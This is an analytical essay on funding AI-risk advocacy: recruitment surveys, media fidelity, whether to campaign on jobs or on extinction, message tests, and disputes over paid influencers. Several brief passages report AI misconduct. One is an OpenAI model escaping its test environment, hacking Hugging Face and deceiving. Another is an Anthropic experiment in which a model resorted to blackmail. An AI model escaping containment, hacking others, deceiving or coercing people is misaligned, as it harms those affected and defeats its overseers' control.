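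No single author received nearly as many mentions as the university groups. Together, the six writers received 101 mentions, compared with 120 for university groups and conferences, though one person could name several of each. Writing was therefore a major influence, but more than a third of the writers' mentions went to Yudkowsky. Bergal lists no news outlet or video channel among the influences. This is weak evidence against video, because the answers mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, before most current videos about AI risk existed.

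*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports on an earlier survey that asked for more detail. Most of its 217 respondents were people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers had picked out as likely to have especially valuable careers. The survey asked about 34 organizations, works and meeting places by name. Respondents gave organizations 60 to 70 percent of the credit, books and other content 20 to 30 percent, and groups and discussion platforms 10 to 20 percent. On a measure that also counted direct contact with particular people, such contact received about 30 percent and content about 15. These figures are shares of credit, so they can't be compared directly with the 2023 figures, which are shares of people.

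Bergal infers that content has to meet a higher standard than an event, because a few books and blogs have had enormous influence but most people who produce content should expect little reach. A retreat or course can be worthwhile without being exceptionally good. Even an average retreat for thirty students introduces them all to professionals, while an average video may reach almost nobody. ControlAI's own YouTube channel, for example, gets few views. Bergal also guesses from anecdotes that programs and events often make people seriously consider changing careers after a period of following the subject online in a more detached way. Bergal expects this especially of in-person gatherings with others at a similar career stage.

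A 2020 survey result seems to point the other way. Rose had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be more than 100 times as influential as the rest, but the differences were much smaller. However, the survey covered only 34 organizations and authors that people in the field already knew, and didn't ask about blogs that failed to find readers. A donor choosing among new channels can't tell in advance which ones would have made such a list, so the survey understates the risk of paying for something that nobody watches.

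### The people no one surveyed

Rose describes the 2020 results as mainly data about success stories. People who found the community off-putting and left did not take the survey, so a talk that persuaded five future researchers and put off fifty other people would get the same score as one that persuaded five and put off nobody. The 2023 survey has the same gap. The surveys also don't show how many people attended a university group or read an author without changing their plans, so the share of respondents who name an influence is not its success rate.

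The choice of respondents matters even among those who stayed. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey of its own users, 61 percent said it had influenced their careers more than any other EA resource. In the funder's 2023 survey, only 20 percent put it in their top four influences of any kind. The two surveys differed in their questions as well as their respondents. The funder found some of its respondents through organizations that do capacity building, and its own name may have reminded people of the programs it pays for. Bergal acknowledges both problems and says the team tries to correct for them.

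People's memories are also a poor guide to what influenced them. Bergal collected accounts from people whose work seemed important, and admitted that the selection was partly cherry-picked. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing organization Apollo Research, received a copy of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. Asked years later what had mattered most, he named people, personal grants, the MATS research fellowship and the donors who paid for Apollo's start, but not the book. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind began with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction at 14. Then came a summer camp, a student group, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships, and he nearly took a job in finance along the way. The call led to introductions to people working in AI safety, some of whom he already knew.

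It's hard to say how much any one step in such a story contributed. The book or fan fiction and the call may each have been necessary but not sufficient, so several funders could each take credit for the whole career. People probably remember a recent event in which someone took a personal interest in them more easily than something they read years earlier, which would favor programs over content in their accounts.

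Surveys of people in the field measure only recruitment, which is their most important limit for a donor interested in public communication. An article that persuaded 10,000 voters or one senator would not appear in the results if none of them changed careers. The surveys are good evidence that deliberate efforts affect careers, but they can't show that a dollar spent on recruitment does more than a dollar spent on changing public opinion.

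### Where the recruits go

Some recruits end up making AI more capable instead of safer. A commenter on Bergal's article cited an analysis of former MATS fellows in which 49 percent worked on alignment or control, 29 percent did independent alignment research, and 1.4 percent worked on capabilities. That is about 35 people in alignment or control for every one in capabilities. Someone from MATS replied that career data over a longer period gave a ratio of eight to one, but guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers. If that guess is roughly right, the program looks very good at either ratio.

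The worst outcomes may come from a few unusual people, and an average would hide them. When a strategy relies on influencing a few powerful people, a single introduction can do a great deal of damage. Another commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk, and that the overall effect has probably been strongly negative. DeepMind's history gives this some support. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became the company's first investor.

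Bergal answers that anyone who blames capacity building for the companies must also credit it with the whole movement that worries about catastrophe. Without that movement, Bergal thinks, the world would face the same risks with less awareness and less time to prepare. Nobody can test this judgment about how history would have gone. Bergal also argues that AI now attracts so much money and talent that a few more recruits will hardly speed it up, which is a more useful point for deciding on new grants.

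One reader asked whether direct work should take priority over recruitment if powerful AI is close. Bergal replied that some university students do useful work within a year of getting involved, so most capacity building would still be worthwhile. Another commenter predicted that perhaps half of the people who start serious work on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. For that reason, the commenter would put less effort into finding beginners, but agreed that the objection applies much less to policy and communication. If the objection is right about research, capacity-building teams should train more writers and organizers, which would bring them closer to the people who want to address the public.

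### What mass media leaves out

Some effective altruists had decided to avoid mass media long before AI became a public issue. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), Kerry Vaughan set out the reasoning at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and conferences. Fidelity here means how accurate a message remains as people pass it on. Vaughan worried mainly that people would receive a message without the context that made it correct, and less that they would mishear it.

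Vaughan's model has four criteria for judging a medium: how many ideas it can carry, how deeply it can treat them, how much useful feedback it allows, and whether the setting helps people change their minds. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four. A long personal conversation and a conference lasting several days both do well.

Vaughan's main example is earning to give, the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary. Whether this is good advice depends on what the person is best at, who would otherwise take the job, and which skills they would learn in it. Supporters worked through these questions in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan granted that the articles probably reached far more people than the philosophy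 paper, but some readers came away believing that effective altruism was simply about making money and giving it away.

Such publicity could also limit future support. Vaughan draws on a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt that separates how much people know about a set of ideas from how favorably they feel toward them. A campaign that informs people without making them more sympathetic may win some followers quickly but reduce the number who could ever be persuaded. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* concludes that organizers should try to increase knowledge and sympathy together.

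The fidelity model has been influential in effective altruism, but Vaughan supports it with examples rather than measurements, and it suits some messages better than others. Someone choosing a career needs the details that a headline omits, but a voter who wants legislators to slow down AI needs far less detail. Omitting details still matters if it changes what the voter asks for, which could happen if they take superintelligence to mean today's chatbots. ControlAI objects to half-measures out of a similar worry, although it addresses a mass audience.

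Public writing can convey a complicated argument to the few people willing to follow it. Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book did this, and both were long, detailed and available to anyone. Funders who worry about ideas being distorted therefore have more reason to avoid very short formats than to avoid writing for the public.

People who promote AI safety also disagree about how much harm a poor introduction does. 80,000 Hours thinks that few people give up on the subject after one bad impression and that even a mediocre introduction often makes them curious, though it admits that people who stay away are hard to survey. It also thinks the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives. If so, a careless campaign could drive away the people the multiplier argument depends on, even if it attracts many viewers.

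### Talent without political demand

Private meetings with officials avoid most of the fidelity problem, because the person explaining the risk has time to answer questions. ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers suggest this approach can be effective, though the group also campaigns in public. An expert can advise a minister and draft the law, but usually can't offer votes.

An expert who helps write a bill like California's SB 1047 may inform more decision-makers than a campaign would. According to 80,000 Hours, the bill set off a wide public debate and was probably many policymakers' first contact with the central questions of AI governance. Stronger public demand might have prevented the governor's veto, though one case isn't enough to establish that.

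Campos and Schiff think the AI safety field is an elite-led project rather than a mass movement, and that this affects how well it can raise money, win influence and shape policy. They compare it to the nuclear safety community and the people who built the open-source internet, and conclude that it has much to learn from lasting social movements. Small expert communities like these have achieved a good deal, but a treaty or a ban requires more from politicians than a technical standard does. Supporters of a pause have not yet shown that they can draw large crowds. Transformer reported that the whole crowd at a protest in San Francisco, a city increasingly hostile to AI companies, would have fitted into a couple of subway cars.

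The value of a new career in policy work probably depends on public demand for action, though the multiplier argument treats it as fixed. A good adviser is more useful to a legislator whose voters want action, and public demand achieves more when someone has a workable bill ready. A donor who funds only recruitment may therefore produce experts whom politicians ignore, and one who funds only publicity may help pass a bad law.

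Some grants both reach a few people who can act and help reach the public. Aric Floyd told Bergal that a 2022 workshop on AI risk, which spent what he called an absurd amount on each participant, convinced him to do something about the problem. He now hosts *AI in Context*, 80,000 Hours' video series for a broad audience.

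## The case for campaigning on nearer harms instead of extinction

Some people who want governments to prevent extinction from AI think campaigners should talk mostly about nearer harms. They agree with ControlAI and PauseAI that politicians need public pressure, but doubt that warnings of extinction can produce it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this case in detail in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They argue that talk of extinction has not led to lasting mobilization, while worries about jobs, relationships and mental health do move people.

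Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters don't care much about an issue, lobbyists and officials settle it, which they expect to favor the AI industry in the US. They note that films have made the public care more about an issue, as *The Day After* (1983) did for nuclear war. Yet they saw no mass movement after three years of prominent warnings about extinction from AI. Polls showed that about 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and the share wasn't growing.

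They also compared worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its 2023 statement, but stayed rare. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher when news outlets covered suicides linked to chatbots. In August 2025, after coverage of the death of a 16-year-old Californian, searches for "AI regulation" also rose. This is weak evidence at best, because people are bound to react more to the death of a child than to a statement by experts. Someone who fears an AI takeover may also never search for "AI extinction".

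Trippenbach and colleagues' verdict also predates September 2026, when a warning about extinction set off the panic online. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that leading researchers backed the warning. So extinction can hold the public's attention at least briefly, though Trippenbach and colleagues were asking about lasting pressure.

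### Why a warning of extinction might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues blame three features of human psychology, including that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, which people defend against by dismissing the reminder or holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. On this account, people notice a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then reject it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's videos with creators have titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", but people can click on such a title and still dismiss the message.

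People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year and 256-fold in two. To someone without a feel for this, a story in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves sounds unrealistic. Even people who follow the subject have this difficulty. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, written by someone who knows a fair amount about AI, says, "I see all the graphs go up, but I don't feel it."

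The remaining barrier is that extinction from AI has no link to most people's lives. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After* is not a counterexample, even though it was also about a catastrophe that had never happened, because its audience knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many people still remembered the Second World War.

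Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no experiment showing that any of these mechanisms affects messages about AI. Research on other subjects raises doubts about whether a personal angle is enough. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports in its title that personalized scenarios make distant policy risks feel close, but people can feel close to a problem without supporting a policy. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomized experiment on climate change with 1,654 people. Some parents read a letter from their future child, some read one from another person in the future, and the rest read a factual report. There was little sign that the letters increased support for climate policy or willingness to donate, or that the child's letter worked better than the stranger's. These results weaken the case for making the extinction message personal more than they weaken Trippenbach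 and colleagues' case for talking about harms that are already happening.

### What the surveys measured

Their evidence on public concern comes from a June 2025 survey published in Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which questioned representative samples of about 2,000 people each in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about particular effects of AI, 60 percent were concerned about relationships and 57 percent about jobs. Among parents, 69 percent worried that their children might develop a romantic relationship with an AI.

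The low ranking may be out of date. In a newer Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*.

Seismic also looked for the people whom a campaign could most easily mobilize. It asked 15 questions designed to divide opinion, each showing two opposed statements and asking respondents to place themselves between them. Analysts combined related answers into a few indices, then used a statistical method to sort respondents into 20 groups. Five groups combined above-average concern about AI, or jobs more exposed to it, with a greater tendency to take civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of them in particular:

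- **Tech-Positive Urbanites**, about 20 million people across the five countries, are educated, use AI a lot and protest much more often than average. Most have mid-level office jobs, and they are twice as likely as other respondents to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.
- **World Guardians**, about 31 million people, are somewhat older and richer, socially progressive, and likely to vote and sign petitions. They feel safer in their own jobs but worry about future generations, and 60 percent think there is too little regulation of AI.

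The survey measured what these people think and how politically active they say they are, but not how they respond to a campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people who already sign petitions and worry about AI will sign petitions about AI. That is plausible, but such people have many causes to choose from. The findings also don't imply that campaigners should keep quiet about larger dangers, since 57 percent of World Guardians worry about AI making decisions in warfare.

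A separate test came closer to measuring mobilization. On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages chosen at random and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about three times on average.

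Jobs scored highest and existential risk lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children also did well and got similar scores, so the exact wording seems to matter least for that theme.

This is useful evidence on which message to put first, but it can't show that any of them works. Respondents had to choose among the four, so one had to rank first even if none would have made anyone act. For the same reason, the lowest-scoring message might still persuade many people who see it alone. Respondents predicted their own behavior, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything.

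Two of the paper's results also complicate its advice. Mental health was among the weaker themes, mostly because of one badly received message about an AI therapist, but even without that message its score was only average. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about their jobs rarely thought of political action and saw retraining as their own responsibility, so worry about jobs may not lead them to contact Congress.

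Controlled experiments show that messages about extinction have some effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. In two of the experiments, the catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such risks by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants still worried more about immediate harms, and the catastrophic headlines didn't consistently reduce that worry. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this as evidence that concern about one risk rarely displaces concern about another. If so, a campaign could use both messages.

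### Starting with jobs and ending with extinction

Engagious, a US message-testing firm, tried a combined message in the summer of 2026. On July 28 and 29 it played a script about AI risk to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It revised the script and held a second round on August 13 and 20. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the same sequence worked for both sexes and both ideologies:

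1. Current problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems: an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI itself threatening humans.
4. Government action, including safety tests by the Department of Energy, mandatory reports of incidents, and a "kill switch" in case of a crisis.

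In a dial test, participants continuously rate how much they agree with or like what they are hearing, on a scale from 0 to 100. Engagious records the ratings every second and follows the group's average, then asks participants about the peaks and dips, according to its *Dial Testing Group vs. Focus Group*. Engagious moved its tests online in 2020. In online tests, participants move an on-screen slider while they watch (Dialsmith, 2021).

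The first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Between the rounds, full details emerged of how OpenAI's models, without any human involvement, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants hadn't heard it, many were horrified, and they no longer saw the claims about future problems as fearmongering. If that result holds up, real incidents will help campaigners more than warnings from famous people.

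Participants in the first round supported all six government measures that Engagious presented, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This favors Trippenbach and colleagues, because it suggests that people can support a safety law without accepting the argument about extinction. But Engagious still included extinction in the final script. It used the nearer harms to gain the audience's trust and then talked about the larger danger, so its result supports presenting nearer harms first more than it supports leaving extinction out.

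These tests can't show how large any effect was. Researchers can estimate the difference a message makes only by comparing people who heard it with similar people who didn't, and Engagious had no such comparison group. A few focus groups also don't represent the country. Engagious changed several things between the rounds, including replacing an argument that AI makes people dumber with one about dehumanization. In the second script, it also openly admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes, or simply different participants, could explain part of the improvement. Engagious expected from the start that current problems should come first and reported no test of another order, so a script that began with the Hugging Face incident might have done just as well. It also didn't publish scores or group sizes.

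### Why some people reject the extinction statement

Another way to choose a message is to ask people why they reject the existing one. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization with roots in effective altruism, asked 1,101 Americans about the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement, which places extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyzes the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed, each of which could contain several reasons.

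| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many objected specifically to the comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad," and others found the comparison unfair or extreme. People who object to it may still support action on AI, so a campaign might win them over by dropping the comparison and keeping the warning. Rethink Priorities was cautious on this point. The comparison may also help by making clear that the danger is much greater than job losses, and the study didn't test the statement without it.

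The answers support parts of the case for nearer harms. People who said AI wasn't a threat yet often treated that as reason enough not to act now, as one would expect if they underestimate how fast it is improving. One respondent pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. That objection is much weaker now, and the Hugging Face story is a more direct answer to it than a message about jobs would be.

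Only about ten respondents dismissed the danger as science fiction, so campaigners may worry too much about that reaction. But people often don't know their own reasons, as Rethink Priorities acknowledged, and someone who avoids thinking about death is unlikely to write that down. The sample was also small and young, with a median age of 30 among those who disagreed. Respondents who put other problems first made up only about 11 percent of all respondents.

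### Laws that miss the danger

If campaigns on jobs and children succeed, they may produce the half-measures that ControlAI fears, because the people who join will want laws about jobs and children. Leicht writes in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to attract a large membership, so organizers would recruit people who fear unemployment, care about the environment or dislike technology companies. Those concerns are easier to understand and could gradually become the movement's demands. A politician could then satisfy voters who "want AI regulation" with a law that doesn't make advanced AI any safer.

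Leicht thinks organizers would struggle to bring such a movement back on course. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the figures to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits. Nobody can measure reductions in extinction risk, so leaders can't easily show members that last year's demand no longer helps. Campaigns on specific harms have already won specific laws, such as bans on facial recognition in San Francisco and other cities. But a researcher from Social Change Lab, writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), described such successes as scattered and local, with little bearing on AI's larger risks.

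Trippenbach and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a campaign could end with age limits for chatbots or parental controls that calm the public but change little else. But they think outrage over chatbot suicides could also lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator with the staff and legal powers to test chatbots for harm to teenagers could later use the same staff and powers to test for more dangerous abilities. They compare this path to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. They call the comparison an aid to thinking, not a prediction, and say broader laws will come only if campaigners deliberately push for them.

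Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answered the objection by telling Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that show up will shape the law. On that view, a safety movement that stays away to keep its message pure would have no influence over the law. The alliance may be hard to build, though. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, towns that oppose data centers and researchers who write about superintelligence.

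Leicht accepts some campaigns on nearer harms, but he prefers that they come from separate groups that each speak for people with a real stake in one issue, such as artists on copyright or workers on automation. His example is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups can support safety advocates in a particular fight without having to represent the whole cause.

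A donor who mainly fears extinction may make less difference by funding the more popular message about everyday harms. Worry about those harms is growing anyway. The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in a 2026 poll (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Other funders, such as the foundations in Humanity AI, already pay for work on these harms.

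### Whether it is honest

A campaign that focuses on jobs because its donors fear extinction may mislead the people it recruits. *The current AI strategic landscape* calls for people to work honestly on what they believe in. Its author, who has long campaigned on inequality and emissions, hopes for a movement that includes everyone but has no interest in posing as a conservative to get it.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories such as a teenager's suicide "regardless of how common they may be". People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues say that coverage of a teenager's suicide therefore makes people think such deaths are more common than they may be. Campaigners who follow the advice rely on their audience making this mistake. They could tell the same story honestly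 by adding what researchers know about how often such deaths happen.

Other defenses of the strategy don't involve deception. Someone can sincerely fear extinction and also want to protect children from manipulative chatbots. John Sherman, who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, openly says that extinction is his main concern, but told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." The Engagious script also openly states that AI itself could threaten humans.

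McCoy goes further and argues that lost jobs and surveillance stem from the same problem that extinction campaigners are fighting, which is that rich investors and executives have too much power and no guardrails. If he is right, a jobs campaign also addresses a source of extinction risk. But the two issues only partly overlap. An AI system that always obeyed its owner could still put millions of people out of work, and one that escaped control could kill people before unemployment rose. A reader of Transformer objected on similar grounds that job loss is a problem of governance, not of safety.

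Building a coalition of people with different worries is ordinary politics. It becomes deceptive when organizers hide an aim that their supporters might reject, such as a halt to AI development, which some supporters would see as a threat to their jobs. Organizers can avoid this by saying who pays for the campaign and which laws they want.

### What would decide between the messages

Trippenbach and colleagues call for controlled studies that show people different messages and measure what they think and do afterward. A good study would randomly assign people to a message about jobs or children, a message about extinction, the Engagious sequence, or something unrelated. Weeks later, researchers would ask participants how highly they ranked AI among political issues, whether they had contacted a legislator, and what they had asked for.

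What people ask legislators for matters as much as how many people write. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 300 of every 10,000 people who see a message about jobs write to a legislator, and 10 percent of those ask for mandatory safety testing. That makes 30 letters asking for testing. If a message about extinction leads only 60 of every 10,000 to write, but 70 percent of those ask for testing, it produces 42.

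That calculation assumes that legislators read the letters for their content. If they mostly count them and leave the details of the law to experts, the message about jobs is more effective because it produces 300 letters instead of 60. An experiment on voters can't settle this, so researchers would also have to count how many of the laws that follow campaigns on jobs and children require companies to test their most capable systems, and how many only set age limits.

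## The case against paying for public alarm

Campaigners who warn about jobs and those who warn about extinction both want donors to pay for making people worry. Other critics object to that spending whatever the message. Some of these critics invest in AI companies or speak for them, but others are journalists who distrust the companies at least as much as they distrust the campaigners, so donors can't dismiss the whole case as industry lobbying.

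### A few donors behind many voices

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the charge in November 2025. He wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the US, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

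Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and concludes that the movement is top-down rather than grassroots.

Her argument holds even if everyone involved is sincere. Suppose a senator hears about AI risk in the same month from a think tank, a youth group, a newspaper and a pollster. The senator will probably take this as four independent signs of concern. If one donor pays for all four, they are weaker evidence than four independent signs would be, because that donor chose which people could afford to speak.

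Weiss-Blatt's total was a little over $1 billion when Sacks cited it, and about $2.9 billion in the version of her map dated October 17, 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly $2.1 billion of the newer figure, or about 71 percent. The total combines past grants with projections, and the projections have a large effect on the total because funding is growing quickly. Coefficient expected to commit about twice as much in 2026 as in 2024 and 2025 combined.

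The map is good evidence that funding is concentrated, but a poor guide to how much of it pays for propaganda. It covers hundreds of entities, including university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, and most of the money in the field pays for research and training. FLI's $8 million campaign, the Tarbell Center's $10 million pledge and Open Philanthropy's $7.3 million for Kurzgesagt would together make up less than 1 percent of $2.9 billion. Other communication projects would raise that share, but calling the whole sum a publicity budget would be misleading. A critic can fairly answer that research also shapes opinion, since reporters quote the researchers.

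Sacks's comparison with China is weaker evidence than the map. The two countries differ in their news media, their politics and their recent economic growth, and any of these could explain a gap of 44 points. To test his claim, someone would have to check whether concern rose most where or when donors spent the most.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaire donors talk about extinction. If the donors had bought public opinion, he argued, the public would share their main worry. This argument was strong in 2025, but it has lost some force since FLI began to advertise about children and jobs, because a donor who fears extinction may now be paying to promote the more popular worries too.

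After the panic of September 2026, Tenbarge (2026) described a billionaire campaign to profit from people's panic in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, and noted that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, replied that no paid campaign could get more than 100 million views on X in a day, and that the AI industry would have a much better image if one could. This rebuts the idea that someone bought the post's success, but not Weiss-Blatt's account of a slower process, in which years of grants produce the researchers who can confirm such a warning when it comes.

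The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes a narrower charge, that the advocacy group Humans First is a fake grassroots movement effective altruists built to win over conservatives. Its evidence includes that a correspondent for Steve Bannon's show *War Room* was chosen as a co-founder, and that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the founding document. But any group that wanted conservative support would recruit well-known conservatives. The charge would be more serious if Humans First had no active members, or if its donors rather than its members set its positions.

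### Paying the messenger

On September 5, 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large YouTube audience, posted a video about being offered money to tell viewers that AI would kill them. According to Huxiu's Chinese article *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is creating our AI anxiety?", 2026), the offer came from a lobbying firm that would not say who was paying. The firm had already written a script that specified which papers to cite, which warnings to repeat and how frightened to look, and it left little room for changes. She turned down the offer. She also said that other people pay creators to promote optimism about AI, and that most creators never disclose such deals.

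4 gravitons' *Everybody Who Isn’t ”Viewers Like You* (2026), a post on a physicist's blog, gives a different account of who was behind the offer, saying that effective altruists apparently approached her as part of their grants for educational videos. Neither account names the firm or includes an answer from it, and Huxiu adds that the offer left no further money trail. The story therefore shows only what one creator says someone proposed, and doesn't establish that any of the known funders works this way.

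The blog also defends the practice. Public television in the US has long taken money from foundations and government agencies that want children to learn particular things. People accept this because the presenters teach settled facts without claiming to investigate anything. Some science channels do the same. Hossenfelder's viewers come for her own verdict on other people's claims, so the same grant would compromise her. On this view, the offer was reasonable but the firm sent it to the wrong person.

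That distinction is useful, but extinction from AI doesn't fit well on the teaching side. A children's program about the alphabet has no serious opponents, whereas experts disagree about whether AI threatens human survival, so a presenter who teaches the danger as settled fact has taken a side. The defense works better for videos about how AI systems behave in tests or how fast they are improving, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some of the funded videos stick to those subjects.

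Hank Green's case is more typical than Hossenfelder's because he took the money and has explained himself. A post on the blog fromjason.xyz singled out Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI among the sources he cited in his video *We've Lost Control of AI*. Green read out the Center's 2023 statement but omitted the word "extinction", while the description under the video named that risk and encouraged viewers to sign up with ControlAI. If he did so deliberately, he made the message milder than the sponsor's own view, and viewers who followed the link would have found a more alarming cause than the one he had described.

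Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wants viewers to hear a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with one of the writers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He also said he leans toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". So ControlAI paid someone who doesn't share its central belief, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he sold his opinions. This is also a problem for ControlAI, since viewers might reasonably ask why the presenter isn't more worried.

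Campaigns also recruit ordinary people, who can be more persuasive than celebrities. Huxiu found a page on which the public relations firm People First sought construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to make videos for FLI's "Protect What's Human" campaign. A teacher who already worries about AI can be paid to say so without lying, but viewers who aren't told about the fee are likely to think the complaint is spontaneous.

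Critics object when context is left out, as well as when sponsors aren't named. Huxiu's example is an Anthropic experiment in which a model used blackmail 96 percent of the time. The researchers had closed off every legitimate way out, and the rate under normal conditions was zero, but headlines and short videos gave the 96 percent figure without the conditions. The success of Spartz's "murder" title shows how well the market rewards this kind of presentation. A sponsor could counteract that by paying for accuracy instead of views.

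The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* makes a similar accusation about news coverage. It attacks the Tarbell Center's fellowships, which pay reporters to work in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, NBC News and *The Guardian* for up to two years, and calls the reporters stenographers. The Dossier is right that a newsroom with a free reporter on the AI beat will publish more about AI. To show that the funding also slants the coverage, someone would have to compare the fellows' articles with those of their unfunded colleagues.

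### What US law makes a sponsor disclose

US federal law may not clearly require creators to name the sponsor of a video that says AI endangers humanity and mentions no product or candidate. The Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides tell people who are paid to promote a product to disclose the connection clearly. The guides deal with commerce, and it is doubtful how far they apply to a video that promotes only an opinion about AI. The Federal Election Commission requires disclaimers on many paid political advertisements, but mainly on those about candidates, and it has declined to make influencers disclose that a campaign paid them. YouTube makes creators declare paid promotions, but its standard label doesn't tell viewers who paid.

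The best-documented use of this gap is by Build American AI, an advocacy group with industry money on the other side of the debate. Tech Oversight (2026) carries a *WIRED* report on the group. In April 2026, two influencers who post about motherhood and family life, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, told their audiences that the US must keep building AI. Both marked the posts as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser. Huxiu puts the group's rate at $5,000 a video.

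Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes a larger operation, in which someone probably paid over 80 influencers on X, over more than a year, to promote articles that mostly favored the AI industry, including some that attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship. The claim is uncertain because Model Republic inferred the payments and belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies.

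Safety campaigners can't excuse their own undisclosed payments by pointing to the industry's. But critics who object to the practice itself would criticize both sides for it.

### Whether warnings help the companies

Many critics on the left think that talk of extinction helps AI companies, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful and so perhaps very valuable. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that stories about rogue systems win press coverage and impress investors, and that the companies are the greater threat, especially to the environment.

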